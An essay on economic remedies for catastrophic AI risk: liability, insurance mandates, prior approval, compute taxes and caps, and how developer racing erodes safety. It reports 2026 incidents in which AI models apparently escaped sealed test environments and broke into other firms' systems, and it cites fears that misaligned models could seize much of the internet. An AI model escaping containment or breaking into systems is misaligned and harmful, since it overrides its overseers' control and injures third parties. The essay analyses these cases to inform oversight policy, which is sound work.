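Ball's attack would do 500 times as much damage as NotPetya. Even if Hugging Face's losses were the full $100 million that Delangue demanded, they would be 1/17,500 of Anthropic's market value, and OpenAI could easily pay that much. A developer's inability to pay is therefore irrelevant for accidents of this size. The evidence supports ordinary precautions, such as sealing test machines, reading the logs and telling victims what happened.

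A claim of harm in the trillions has to extrapolate from this record, and some claims extrapolate further than others. In cybersecurity, AI models have already broken into well-run companies without human direction, and one developer now rates its model as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. There is no evidence that an attacker could do this to thousands of organisations at once, faster than defenders using similar models could repair the damage. In biology, models clearly help novices answer questions and write procedures, but the largest trial found no clear gain in finished laboratory work, and there is little controlled evidence on how much models help trained people. Extinction has no smaller version to extrapolate from, so estimates of its likelihood rest on arguments about how future systems might behave. The estimates of the people who have studied those arguments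 most closely differ by a factor of eight.

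## Would liability, insurance or prior approval close the gap?

Anthropic's owners would turn down the $1 billion safety measure in Ball's example because it is worth only about $875 million to them, although it is worth far more to society. To close such gaps, a government can make developers pay after a disaster, require them to insure against one, charge them in advance, or hold a model back until someone has tested it.

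### Paying after the disaster

Liability is the cheapest remedy to run, because courts already exist and act only when something has gone wrong. Its deterrent effect weakens once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, though it weakens faster under some liability rules than others. A measure that costs $4 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion attack from 0.2 to 0.1 percent is worth buying, because it prevents $5 billion of expected damage.

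Under strict liability, the measure saves a company worth $1.75 trillion only 0.1 percent of its value, or $1.75 billion. Under a negligence rule, it saves the company 0.2 percent, or $3.5 billion, because a careful company escapes liability entirely, but the company still refuses. In practice, courts also compare a company with the rest of its industry, so if every developer skips a precaution, skipping it may not count as negligent.

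Punitive damages for near misses are meant to get around the limit by charging developers for a disaster before it happens. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts also award them when a developer causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

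Suppose 1 in 1,000 accidents of a certain kind turns into a $5 trillion disaster, and the company can lose only $1.75 trillion when it does. Spreading the missing $3.25 trillion over the other 999 accidents, the near misses, would add about $3.25 billion in punitive damages to each. Anthropic could pay that, and would then have the right incentive. But if a near miss did $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 325 times the harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above single-digit multiples would be constitutional, which suggests a ceiling of about $90 million. Even without that ceiling, the method works only if near misses far outnumber disasters. If half of all such accidents became disasters, the charge for each near miss would be $3.25 trillion, which the company could not pay.

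Large awards would also discourage developers from looking for accidents. Anthropic found its six break-ins only by searching its own test records, and a company that expected to pay $3.25 billion for each discovery would have a strong reason not to search. To avoid this, courts would have to award much less for accidents that developers report themselves and much more for those they hide.

### How compulsory insurance works

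Compulsory insurance spreads a bill too large for a developer to pay into annual premiums. A legislature sets the amount of cover a developer must hold before it may operate. An insurer bases the premium on its estimate of the chance of a claim, and charges careful developers less if it can tell which ones they are. It can also inspect a developer, insist on particular precautions, or refuse cover, which would shut the developer down.

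Insurance also gives a developer less reason to avoid accidents, because the insurer pays for them. Economists call this *moral hazard*. An insurance mandate reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure to prevent accidents outweighs the moral hazard.

The main distinction in Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, but the company did not fund the research, and some of the conclusions are unwelcome to insurers.

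When a chatbot invents facts or a coding agent breaks a customer's system, the customer can leave, so a developer that fixes the problem wins business. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups already insure against such failures. Trout found little sign that developers take too little care to prevent them, and virtually no evidence of an insurance market failure that would justify a mandate.

The case for a mandate is strongest for rare, sudden accidents that cost outsiders more than $100 million. Trout's example, published in December 2025, was a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a much milder accident of the same kind. These accidents harm people who are not customers, so competition for customers does little to prevent them.

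The research on pollution insurance that Trout reviews is consistent with this. Insurance sometimes led firms to pollute more where spills were small and frequent, but it seems to have reduced the harm from large oil spills and leaking storage tanks. These industries had years of accident records, while frontier AI has almost none.

### Why insurers may add little for the largest developers

The largest commercial insurance policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars, and Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. If Anthropic held that much, the $1 billion measure in Ball's example would reduce its expected claims by 1/2,000 of $20 billion, or $10 million. That would raise the measure's value to Anthropic from $875 million to $885 million, and the company would still refuse to spend $1 billion on it.

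For a start-up worth $5 billion, by contrast, $20 billion of cover would multiply the amount at stake by five. When Trout wrote, a $20 billion judgment might well have bankrupted Anthropic too, as it was valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic's growth since then has strengthened his conclusion that inability to pay is not the main reason to make the largest developers insure.

Trout expects more from the insurer's inspectors than from its premiums. An insurer doesn't care which developer wins the market, so it has no reason to trade safety for speed. It can also pay for safety research that a single developer would underfund because rivals would copy the results.

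Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, and only against named catastrophes. A mandate that was easy to satisfy would do almost nothing. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a law that let insurers keep those exclusions could make developers buy policies that don't cover the cyberattack Ball describes. Trout would also ban *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If Microsoft insured itself through a captive, it would still pay claims with its own money, and no outsider would inspect it.

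Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 8 percent, $300 million of cover costs $24 million a year. If the true chance of a claim were 0.2 percent a year, expected claims would be $600,000. Nearly all of the premium would then pay for the insurer's uncertainty, and a developer that halved its risk would reduce expected claims by $300,000.

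To address the shortage, Trout proposes a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about the models than any insurer. But the members would also decide how strictly it inspects them. Trout also acknowledges that no insurer is well placed to prevent deliberate crime, so the mandate fits an escaped model better than the criminal attack Ball describes.

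### What the nuclear industry did

American nuclear power offers the closest precedent. No insurer would cover the first reactors, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which brought in private insurers and promised government money for losses beyond what they could cover. In 1975 Congress replaced most of that promise with cover shared among reactor operators. Today operators buy about $500 million of cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, the operators of every American reactor pay a share, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to that amount.

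The two layers give operators very different incentives. The insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants and adjust each plant's premium based on what they find. Operators pay nothing into the shared layer until a disaster happens, and then pay roughly the same for each reactor, so a careful operator gets no discount.

Both layers were in place when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The operators set up two bodies only after the accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout infers that premiums companies pay every year do more to make them police one another than a bill that may never arrive.

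That is plausible, but the accident also frightened the whole industry and brought a public backlash, so the timing doesn't prove it. The institute's private inspectors had power partly because the federal regulator could revoke a plant's licence. The institute once forced out a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

Sixteen billion dollars would cover very little of the largest losses imagined for AI, only 0.3 percent of Ball's $5 trillion. The useful part of the precedent is the inspection system, which would cost about the same whatever the size of the disaster.

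### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes extending the shared layer to AI without a fixed limit. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. American states already have a similar system in which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

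Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft are together worth about $8.75 trillion. That is more than Ball's attack would cost, though less than the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. Victims could collect much less than $8.75 trillion, because share prices would fall after such a disaster and most of the companies' value is not cash. But the owners would have far more at stake than they do now.

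Shared liability would make careful companies pay for careless ones, but it would also give them a financial interest in the careless ones' precautions. Suppose a small developer worth $10 billion can spend $50 million to cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The precaution prevents $500 million of expected damage, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to it and it refuses. Shared liability doesn't change that, but it makes the developer's rivals liable for the other $490 billion, so the precaution is worth $490 million to them.

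In Coase's terms, this is an improvement, because four large companies can bargain with the small developer and millions of potential victims cannot. The companies would be willing to pay for the precaution themselves. But the small developer can exploit this. It could ask for $400 million to take a $50 million precaution, and it could ask for more if it looked more dangerous.

The rivals could try to threaten it instead. Those that sell cloud computing might refuse to serve it, but antitrust law exists to prevent large companies from jointly shutting out a small competitor. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for safety agreements, but the rivals would still need to inspect a competitor's laboratory to know whether its precautions were real. Nuclear operators could inspect one another fairly easily, because most of them were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

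Friedman's main reply to the objection is that a company should have to lose everything before its rivals pay. This stops the shared fund from making the careless company more careless, but doesn't make it more careful. Friedman also worries that bankrupting a developer might scatter its staff and technology among less scrupulous owners, so he considers letting the rivals' payments begin earlier, which would subsidize the careless company.

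The proposed formula has a similar weakness because computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is but barely measure how careful it is. A company that doubled its safety testing would use more computing power and might owe a larger share. The plan would work best among a few developers of similar size that already let outsiders inspect them, and worst with a reckless newcomer, the kind of company it is most important to reach.

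### When the developer honestly thinks the model is safe

All these remedies make a developer pay for harm, so they work only if the developer expects to cause harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies what a regulator should do when the developer is more optimistic than everyone else and nobody can observe how optimistic it is.

The model has two periods. Using the AI is worth *u* to each user, but each user also causes harm *H* to other people. Society gains from a release only if *u* is greater than the expected value of *H*. The developer keeps *u*, because it can charge users that much, and bears almost none of *H*. It therefore releases the AI to everyone at once, even when a trial would be worth a great deal to society.

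A trial on *m* people in the first period reveals *H* with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users needed to reveal *H* with certainty. Because *α* is less than 1, the first few users add the most to this probability. The regulator wants a trial large enough to learn something but small enough to limit the harm if the result is bad.

Suppose 100 million people would each get $100 of value a year from a model. The regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the model is harmless and a 20 percent chance that it does $1,000 of harm a year to each user. Expected harm is $200 per user, so releasing it to everyone immediately would lose $10 billion on average in the first year. Let *κ* be 100 million and *α* be one half. The best trial then has 16 million users. It costs $1.6 billion in expected net harm and has a 40 percent chance of showing whether the model is safe.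 That information is worth $8 billion, because the regulator can approve the model in the second year if it is harmless and ban it if not. The trial is worth 0.4 × $8 billion − $1.6 billion = $1.6 billion.

Now suppose the developer puts the chance of harm at only 5 percent. The table shows the average result over two years under four policies. The middle column assumes the regulator's 20 percent is correct, and the last column assumes the developer's 5 percent is.

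| Policy | Users in year one | If the regulator is right | If the developer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 million | −$20.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Developer pays for harm afterwards | 100 million | −$2.0bn | $14.5bn |
| Developer pays expected harm in advance | 22.6 million | $1.5bn | $5.6bn |
| Trial, then approval or a ban | 16 million | $1.6bn | $4.6bn |

Liability makes the developer withdraw a model once everyone knows it is harmful, so it does much better than no rule. But it doesn't prevent a reckless release to everyone in the first year, because the developer expects to earn $100 per user and pay $50 in damages. If the developer shared the regulator's estimate, it would choose the 16 million trial on its own, and liability would be enough.

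An upfront tax is based on the regulator's estimate, so the developer pays $200 for each user in the first year. It then runs a trial that is too large, because it is overconfident that the results will be good. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's private beliefs, and the developer would exaggerate its worries to pay less. In this example, making the trial too large costs only about $56 million. Guerreiro and colleagues are right that taxes fall short of the ideal result, but an upfront tax can come close.

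This changes in an extension of the model where Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can never pay more than its sales revenue for the period. Damages then cannot exceed $100 per user, so even a developer that agrees with the regulator would expect to pay only $20 per user and would release the model to everyone. The advance tax would also be capped at $100, so a trial would be free to the developer, and it would again include everyone. Society would lose $2 billion on average in both cases. Approval still works because it doesn't require the developer to pay anything.

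That limit applies more to a start-up than to Anthropic. An advance tax on 22.6 million users would cost $4.5 billion, about twice the trial's revenue, but Anthropic could pay it from its reserves. So for the richest developers, disagreement about the risk is a better argument for prior approval than inability to pay, at least for harms of this size.

The approval rule's main advantage is that the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, but the regulator still needs to know nearly everything else, including the model's value, the odds of harm and how much a trial would reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, which in effect assumes that the regulator is right. In their example, approval yields $3.6 billion more than liability if the regulator is right and $9.9 billion less if the developer is right. The regulator would have to be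 right about 73 percent of the time to justify choosing approval over liability, and about 95 percent of the time to justify choosing it over the advance tax.

The trial also has to be able to reveal the danger. Harm in the model grows in proportion to the number of users, which fits fraud or political manipulation. But one criminal with a good AI biology assistant could do enormous harm, and a trial of 16 million people might include several. For such dangers, a small trial with vetted users, or experts who try to misuse the AI, would be safer. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, designed partly to learn about risks. That release shows that such trials are practical, but also that at least one developer will sometimes run them without a rule, in which case the rule adds nothing.

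If a release cannot be undone, a trial release has no value in the model, because nobody can act on what it reveals. The regulator should then permit the release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise.

### Taxing or capping training compute

A regulator could also act on training itself, by taxing or limiting the computing power that developers use. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches. A tax and a cap could produce the same result if officials knew everything, but they differ when companies know their own costs and officials don't. Officials then can't be sure how much computing power companies will use under a tax, or how much a cap will cost them.

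Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) summarise Weitzman's rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their paper. Caps are better than taxes when the marginal cost of cutting back is flatter than the marginal benefit, because a small mistake in the tax then causes a large mistake in the quantity. For training, the cost of cutting back is the value of the computing power developers give up, and the benefit is the harm avoided.

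Suppose officials expect the first unit of computing power to be worth about $100 million to developers and each further unit $1 million less. They aim for 60 units, because the last of these is worth about $40 million and does $40 million of harm. They can either tax each unit at $40 million or cap use at 60 units. If their estimate of each unit's value is $20 million too low, developers will use 80 units under the tax, and if it is $20 million too high, they will use 40. Under the cap, they will use 60 in both cases.

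| How harm grows | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit does $40m of harm | $0 | $200m |
| No harm up to 40 units, then each unit does $2m more harm than the last | $267m | $67m |

A tax is better if each extra unit of computing power adds about the same risk, because developers can use more when it is worth more to them. A cap is better if the risk rises steeply past some point, so people who fear that models above a certain scale will escape human control are right to prefer caps, provided they are right about the scale. But a fixed cap can go out of date. Friedman warns that new designs may reach dangerous abilities with smaller models, and a cap would then restrict harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

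Setting the rate of a tax would be difficult too. A tax equal to the expected harm would depend on whose forecast the government used, and forecasts of extinction risk differ widely. A tax on computing power would discourage training without encouraging care during training, and a developer that ran more safety tests would owe more. Officials could exempt safety work, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety work.

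*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several practical advantages of taxes. Companies already know how to file them, and governments already know how to collect and audit them. Congress can often pass tax laws with a simple majority of the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The revenue could pay for inspectors whom governments struggle to hire. But Faivre and Cen also expect companies to move computation to places with lower taxes, and they note that AI is hard to separate from other computing. A modest tax to fund oversight would hold up better against these problems than a large one meant to charge companies for the risk of catastrophe, because it gives them less reason to move and doesn't need an exact estimate of the harm.

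### Which evidence would favour each instrument

| Instrument | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Victims trace harm to a developer and collect, and most losses stay well below what developers can pay |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Small accidents have the same causes as large ones, and outsiders can detect them |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones of the same size, and insured developers have fewer accidents |
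| Shared residual liability | Developers can verify one another's precautions, and none is both small and very dangerous |
| Trial, then approval | Tests identify dangerous models in advance, and regulators' forecasts beat developers' |
| Tax on computing power | Risk rises steadily with computing power, and little training moves abroad |
| Cap on computing power | Risk rises steeply past a level that regulators can identify and keep up to date |

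Regulators could collect some of this evidence before imposing binding rules. They could apply their proposed approval test to models that developers have already released or used internally, including those that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. If the test flagged the models that broke in and passed most of the others, the case for requiring approval would be much stronger. Insurers could similarly inspect several developers and publish which ones they expect to have accidents.

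## Is the race between developers a market failure?

When Anthropic launches a better model and some of OpenAI's customers switch to it, OpenAI's loss is pecuniary, and the customers usually gain. Likewise, two petrol stations in a price war would both earn more if they agreed to stop, but few economists would want a government to help them do so. A race between AI developers is a market failure only if it has some other effect, such as leading them to spend more on training than the results are worth, or to take less care and leave outsiders with more risk.

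### Spending too much to come first

Economists studying patents worked out how a race can waste money. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models firms competing for an invention that only one of them can patent, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) models a similar race. A firm that joins raises the chance that somebody finds the invention, but it also lowers the other firms' chances of winning. It ignores their loss when deciding whether to join, so too many firms join.

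Suppose an invention is worth $7 billion, both to society and to whoever patents it. Any laboratory that spends $1 billion has an even chance of finding it, and if several succeed, one of them gets the patent at random. Society gains most with two laboratories. The second raises the chance of discovery from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth $1.75 billion, but a third would add only 12.5 points, worth $875 million, which is less than it spends. The third joins anyway because it would win about $2 billion on average, and others keep joining until there are six. Society's average net gain is $3.25 billion with two laboratories and about $0.9 billion with six.

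AI developers also repeat one another's work, since each trains its own model on much the same text. But the example assumes that the winner collects the invention's whole value. If users get more from a model than they pay, or rivals learn from it, a developer earns less than its work is worth, and developers may spend too little. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that, across American companies, the benefit of shared knowledge far outweighed the business that companies took from each other, so research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. Frontier training may be different, but somebody would have to measure both effects there before duplicated spending could justify a rule.

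### A race between two developers

The case about risk is stronger. Suppose two developers have new models ready, and each can either test for another month or release at once. If both test, each earns $5 billion. If only one tests, it earns $1 billion and the other earns $7 billion. If both release at once, neither gets ahead, both cut prices, and each earns $3 billion.

A developer earns $2 billion more by releasing fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release at once and earn $3 billion each, although both would have preferred the careful outcome. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading AI companies. So far, this is the same as the petrol stations' price war. The example differs if people outside the two companies lose $4 billion for each fast release.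 Users, on the other hand, gain from getting a better model a month earlier. The last two columns show the total when each fast release is worth $3 billion or $7 billion to users.

| | Developers' profits | Outsiders' losses | Total without users | Users gain $3bn per fast release | Users gain $7bn per fast release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | $10bn | $0 | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| One fast | $8bn | $4bn | $4bn | $7bn | $11bn |
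| Both fast | $6bn | $8bn | −$2bn | $4bn | $12bn |

A fast release would be worth $3 billion to users if, say, 100 million people each got $30 more out of the new model that month. The race would then be a serious market failure, because it would leave society with $4 billion when it could have had $10 billion. If users gained $7 billion per fast release instead, the race would give the best result and a rule that stopped it would do harm. The race is a failure only if users gain less than $6 billion per fast release, or less than $2 billion if outsiders lose nothing.

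Making developers pay for the harm would end this race, since any charge above $2 billion per fast release would make both of them careful. Rivalry is then part of the incentive gap that liability is meant to close, and the main reason the gap is so wide. But charging the full $4 billion would also stop the race when users gain $7 billion, because the developers don't collect that gain.

Liability can also be too weak, even for a company that can pay. Suppose a fast release did $1.5 billion of harm and was worth $3 billion to users. A developer that paid for all the harm would still earn $0.5 billion more by being fast, so both would race, and the total would be $9 billion instead of $10 billion. Each developer ignores the profit it takes from its rival, which N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston called the "business-stealing effect" in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). This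 effect is an exception to the rule that pecuniary losses don't matter. It arises where prices are well above the cost of serving one more customer, as they probably are for AI models. The exception is narrow, and in this example it changes the outcome only when the harm from each fast release is between $1 billion and $2 billion.

### How rivalry changes the amount of care

Real developers choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

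A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of finishing first rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

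*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for skill all reduce care.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second. It takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead, and full precautions only when Δ is at least *e*. The table applies the formulas with *μ* = 2.

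| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but not always. With *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 and private knowledge, going from two teams to five cuts the chance from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and the strongest of five is rarely weak. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. Two teams that know neither team's capability take full care, but if each learns how strong both are, the chance of disaster rises to 42 percent. The model doesn't cover whether teams can check each other's precautions, which matters much more for an agreement.

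The percentages depend heavily on *e*. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That might describe hostile governments, but a company that loses the race still has a business, and its staff are still alive. With five teams and *e* = 0.1, the chance of disaster is about 12 percent if every team knows all the teams' strengths, 3 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if none knows any team's strength, including its own. The formulas also overstate how much safety a judgment-proof developer would choose, because the model assumes the winning team bears the whole loss from a disaster.

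### Have developers cut corners?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some of the newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, but a GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

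Developers' own safety policies are better evidence, because a company has little to gain from admitting that its rivals affect its standards. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in the same month, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change and remain more protective than that developer. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such a promise alone while competitors pressed ahead.

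Both companies were in effect offering to be careful if the others were, which is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would behave. A more innocent explanation is that if a rival has already released a dangerous model, criminals can use that one, so holding back a second may protect hardly anyone. It may then be reasonable for the second developer to be less cautious. This doesn't justify relaxing precautions against accidents inside a company, such as a model escaping from a test, because another company's accident doesn't make these any less harmful.

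In July 2026, employees of the leading developers described the same pressure in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

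These people know the companies well, and some signed anonymously, which suggests that they thought signing was risky. But they testified to pressure, and their letter doesn't mention a test that a company skipped or an accident that resulted. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which is less than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

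In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei offers evidence on the other side, arguing that rivalry can also produce a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says that almost every time, after a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and some care about safety. But Amodei has a stake in the claim and doesn't name the practices, and companies will mostly copy those that job candidates can see.

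Developers have also slowed down alone. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, and Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a sealed test environment. Neither developer would ever do this in the two-developer game, so the game overstates the pressure to race. But a company may lose little by pausing after an accident, because customers and regulators are watching and it needs to repair its systems anyway. Such a pause is therefore weaker evidence of how developers behave before anything has gone wrong.

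There is good evidence that rivalry makes care more expensive, but little evidence that it has already harmed outsiders. Flawed test environments caused the break-ins of 2026, and a developer with no rivals might have made the same mistakes. Researchers could learn more by checking whether developers shorten their tests when a competitor is about to launch, and whether models released at those times cause more incidents. They would need the start and end dates of those tests, which developers could easily publish.

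### Slowing down together

If rivalry is the problem, the remedy has to apply to every serious competitor, and the simplest remedy is a common standard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework from June 2026, would require frontier developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and regular risk reports, and engage an independent evaluator. In the two-developer game, a rule that neither may release before finishing the month's tests leads to the careful outcome. The developers don't have to trust each other as long as someone enforces the rule.

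A standard also leaves developers free to compete. Whoever meets it first can release first, so each developer has a reason to invent faster tests. But it covers only the precautions that officials know how to specify. That works well enough for sealing test machines or monitoring internal use, but much less well for deciding whether a model shares its developer's goals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting an agreement to slow AI development. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned models might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access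 similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an arrangement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The evaluators matter because a promise to slow down is hard to check. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving their technology while facing a growing risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each firm decides when to stop, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. Suppose another month of development would raise a developer's profits by 1 percent through a better product, and by another 2 percent through customers won from a rival that stands still. Two developers acting together would stop when the monthly risk reached 1 percent. As rivals, they may continue until it reaches 3 percent, because each also counts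 the profit from customers it hopes to take from the other.

That limit holds only if each firm learns immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, each would rather stop second, so both wait. When the delay is short, they go past the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen when each suspects that the other would never stop.

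Better monitoring is only a partial answer, because a firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can first prevent an early joint stop and then, once it is fast enough, make it possible again. The model may overstate the difficulty, since it assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. OpenAI paused training and could resume, so it lost less by stopping first than the model implies. Resident evaluators would help with such pauses by reporting when a company stops and when it restarts.

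A government can avoid the problem of trust by imposing the wait itself. In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, resident evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing. It would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could be used to help build its successor. Unlike a delay before release, this wait would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

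This wait recurs with every generation, so the delays add up. Suppose a developer normally needs 120 days to get from one generation to the next and has to wait another 75. If it can do nothing useful in the meantime, each generation takes 195 days and progress is 38 percent slower. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would allow researchers to reduce the risk greatly. Five such waits would provide one extra year over about two years and eight months. The wait is worthwhile only if researchers learn something during it that they would not have learned anyway. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

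American officials have already delayed particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. These cases show that a government can impose a delay quickly, but they are a poor model for ending a race, because an order that stops one company sends its customers to competitors. A general rule would set the same conditions in advance for every developer above some level of capability.

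No national rule binds foreign developers. If American companies wait 75 days for each of five generations and a Chinese competitor doesn't, an American lead of one year disappears. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader also takes less care as its lead shrinks. Some companies might move their training abroad. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on China while negotiating with it.

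Enmity is probably higher between governments than between companies, and checking compliance takes longer, so a treaty on pacing is the hardest of these remedies to achieve. Narrower agreements are more realistic. For example, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which both sides could use without slowing development.

### A safety pact or a cartel?

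In the two-developer game, an agreement to be careful raises the developers' combined profits from $6 billion to $10 billion, whether or not fast releases harm outsiders. Suppose users gain $3 billion from each fast release. If each one also costs outsiders $4 billion, the agreement raises the total for developers, users and outsiders from $4 billion to $10 billion. If outsiders lose nothing, the agreement cuts that total from $12 billion to $10 billion, and the developers gain at their customers' expense. The developers would sign the agreement in either case, and could describe it as a safety measure.

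This is why the companies' enthusiasm has not reassured their critics. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call within hours. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called them "regulatory capture". The critics are right that the leading companies would profit from a slowdown, but that would be true even if the slowdown were justified,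 so it doesn't show whether the public would gain.

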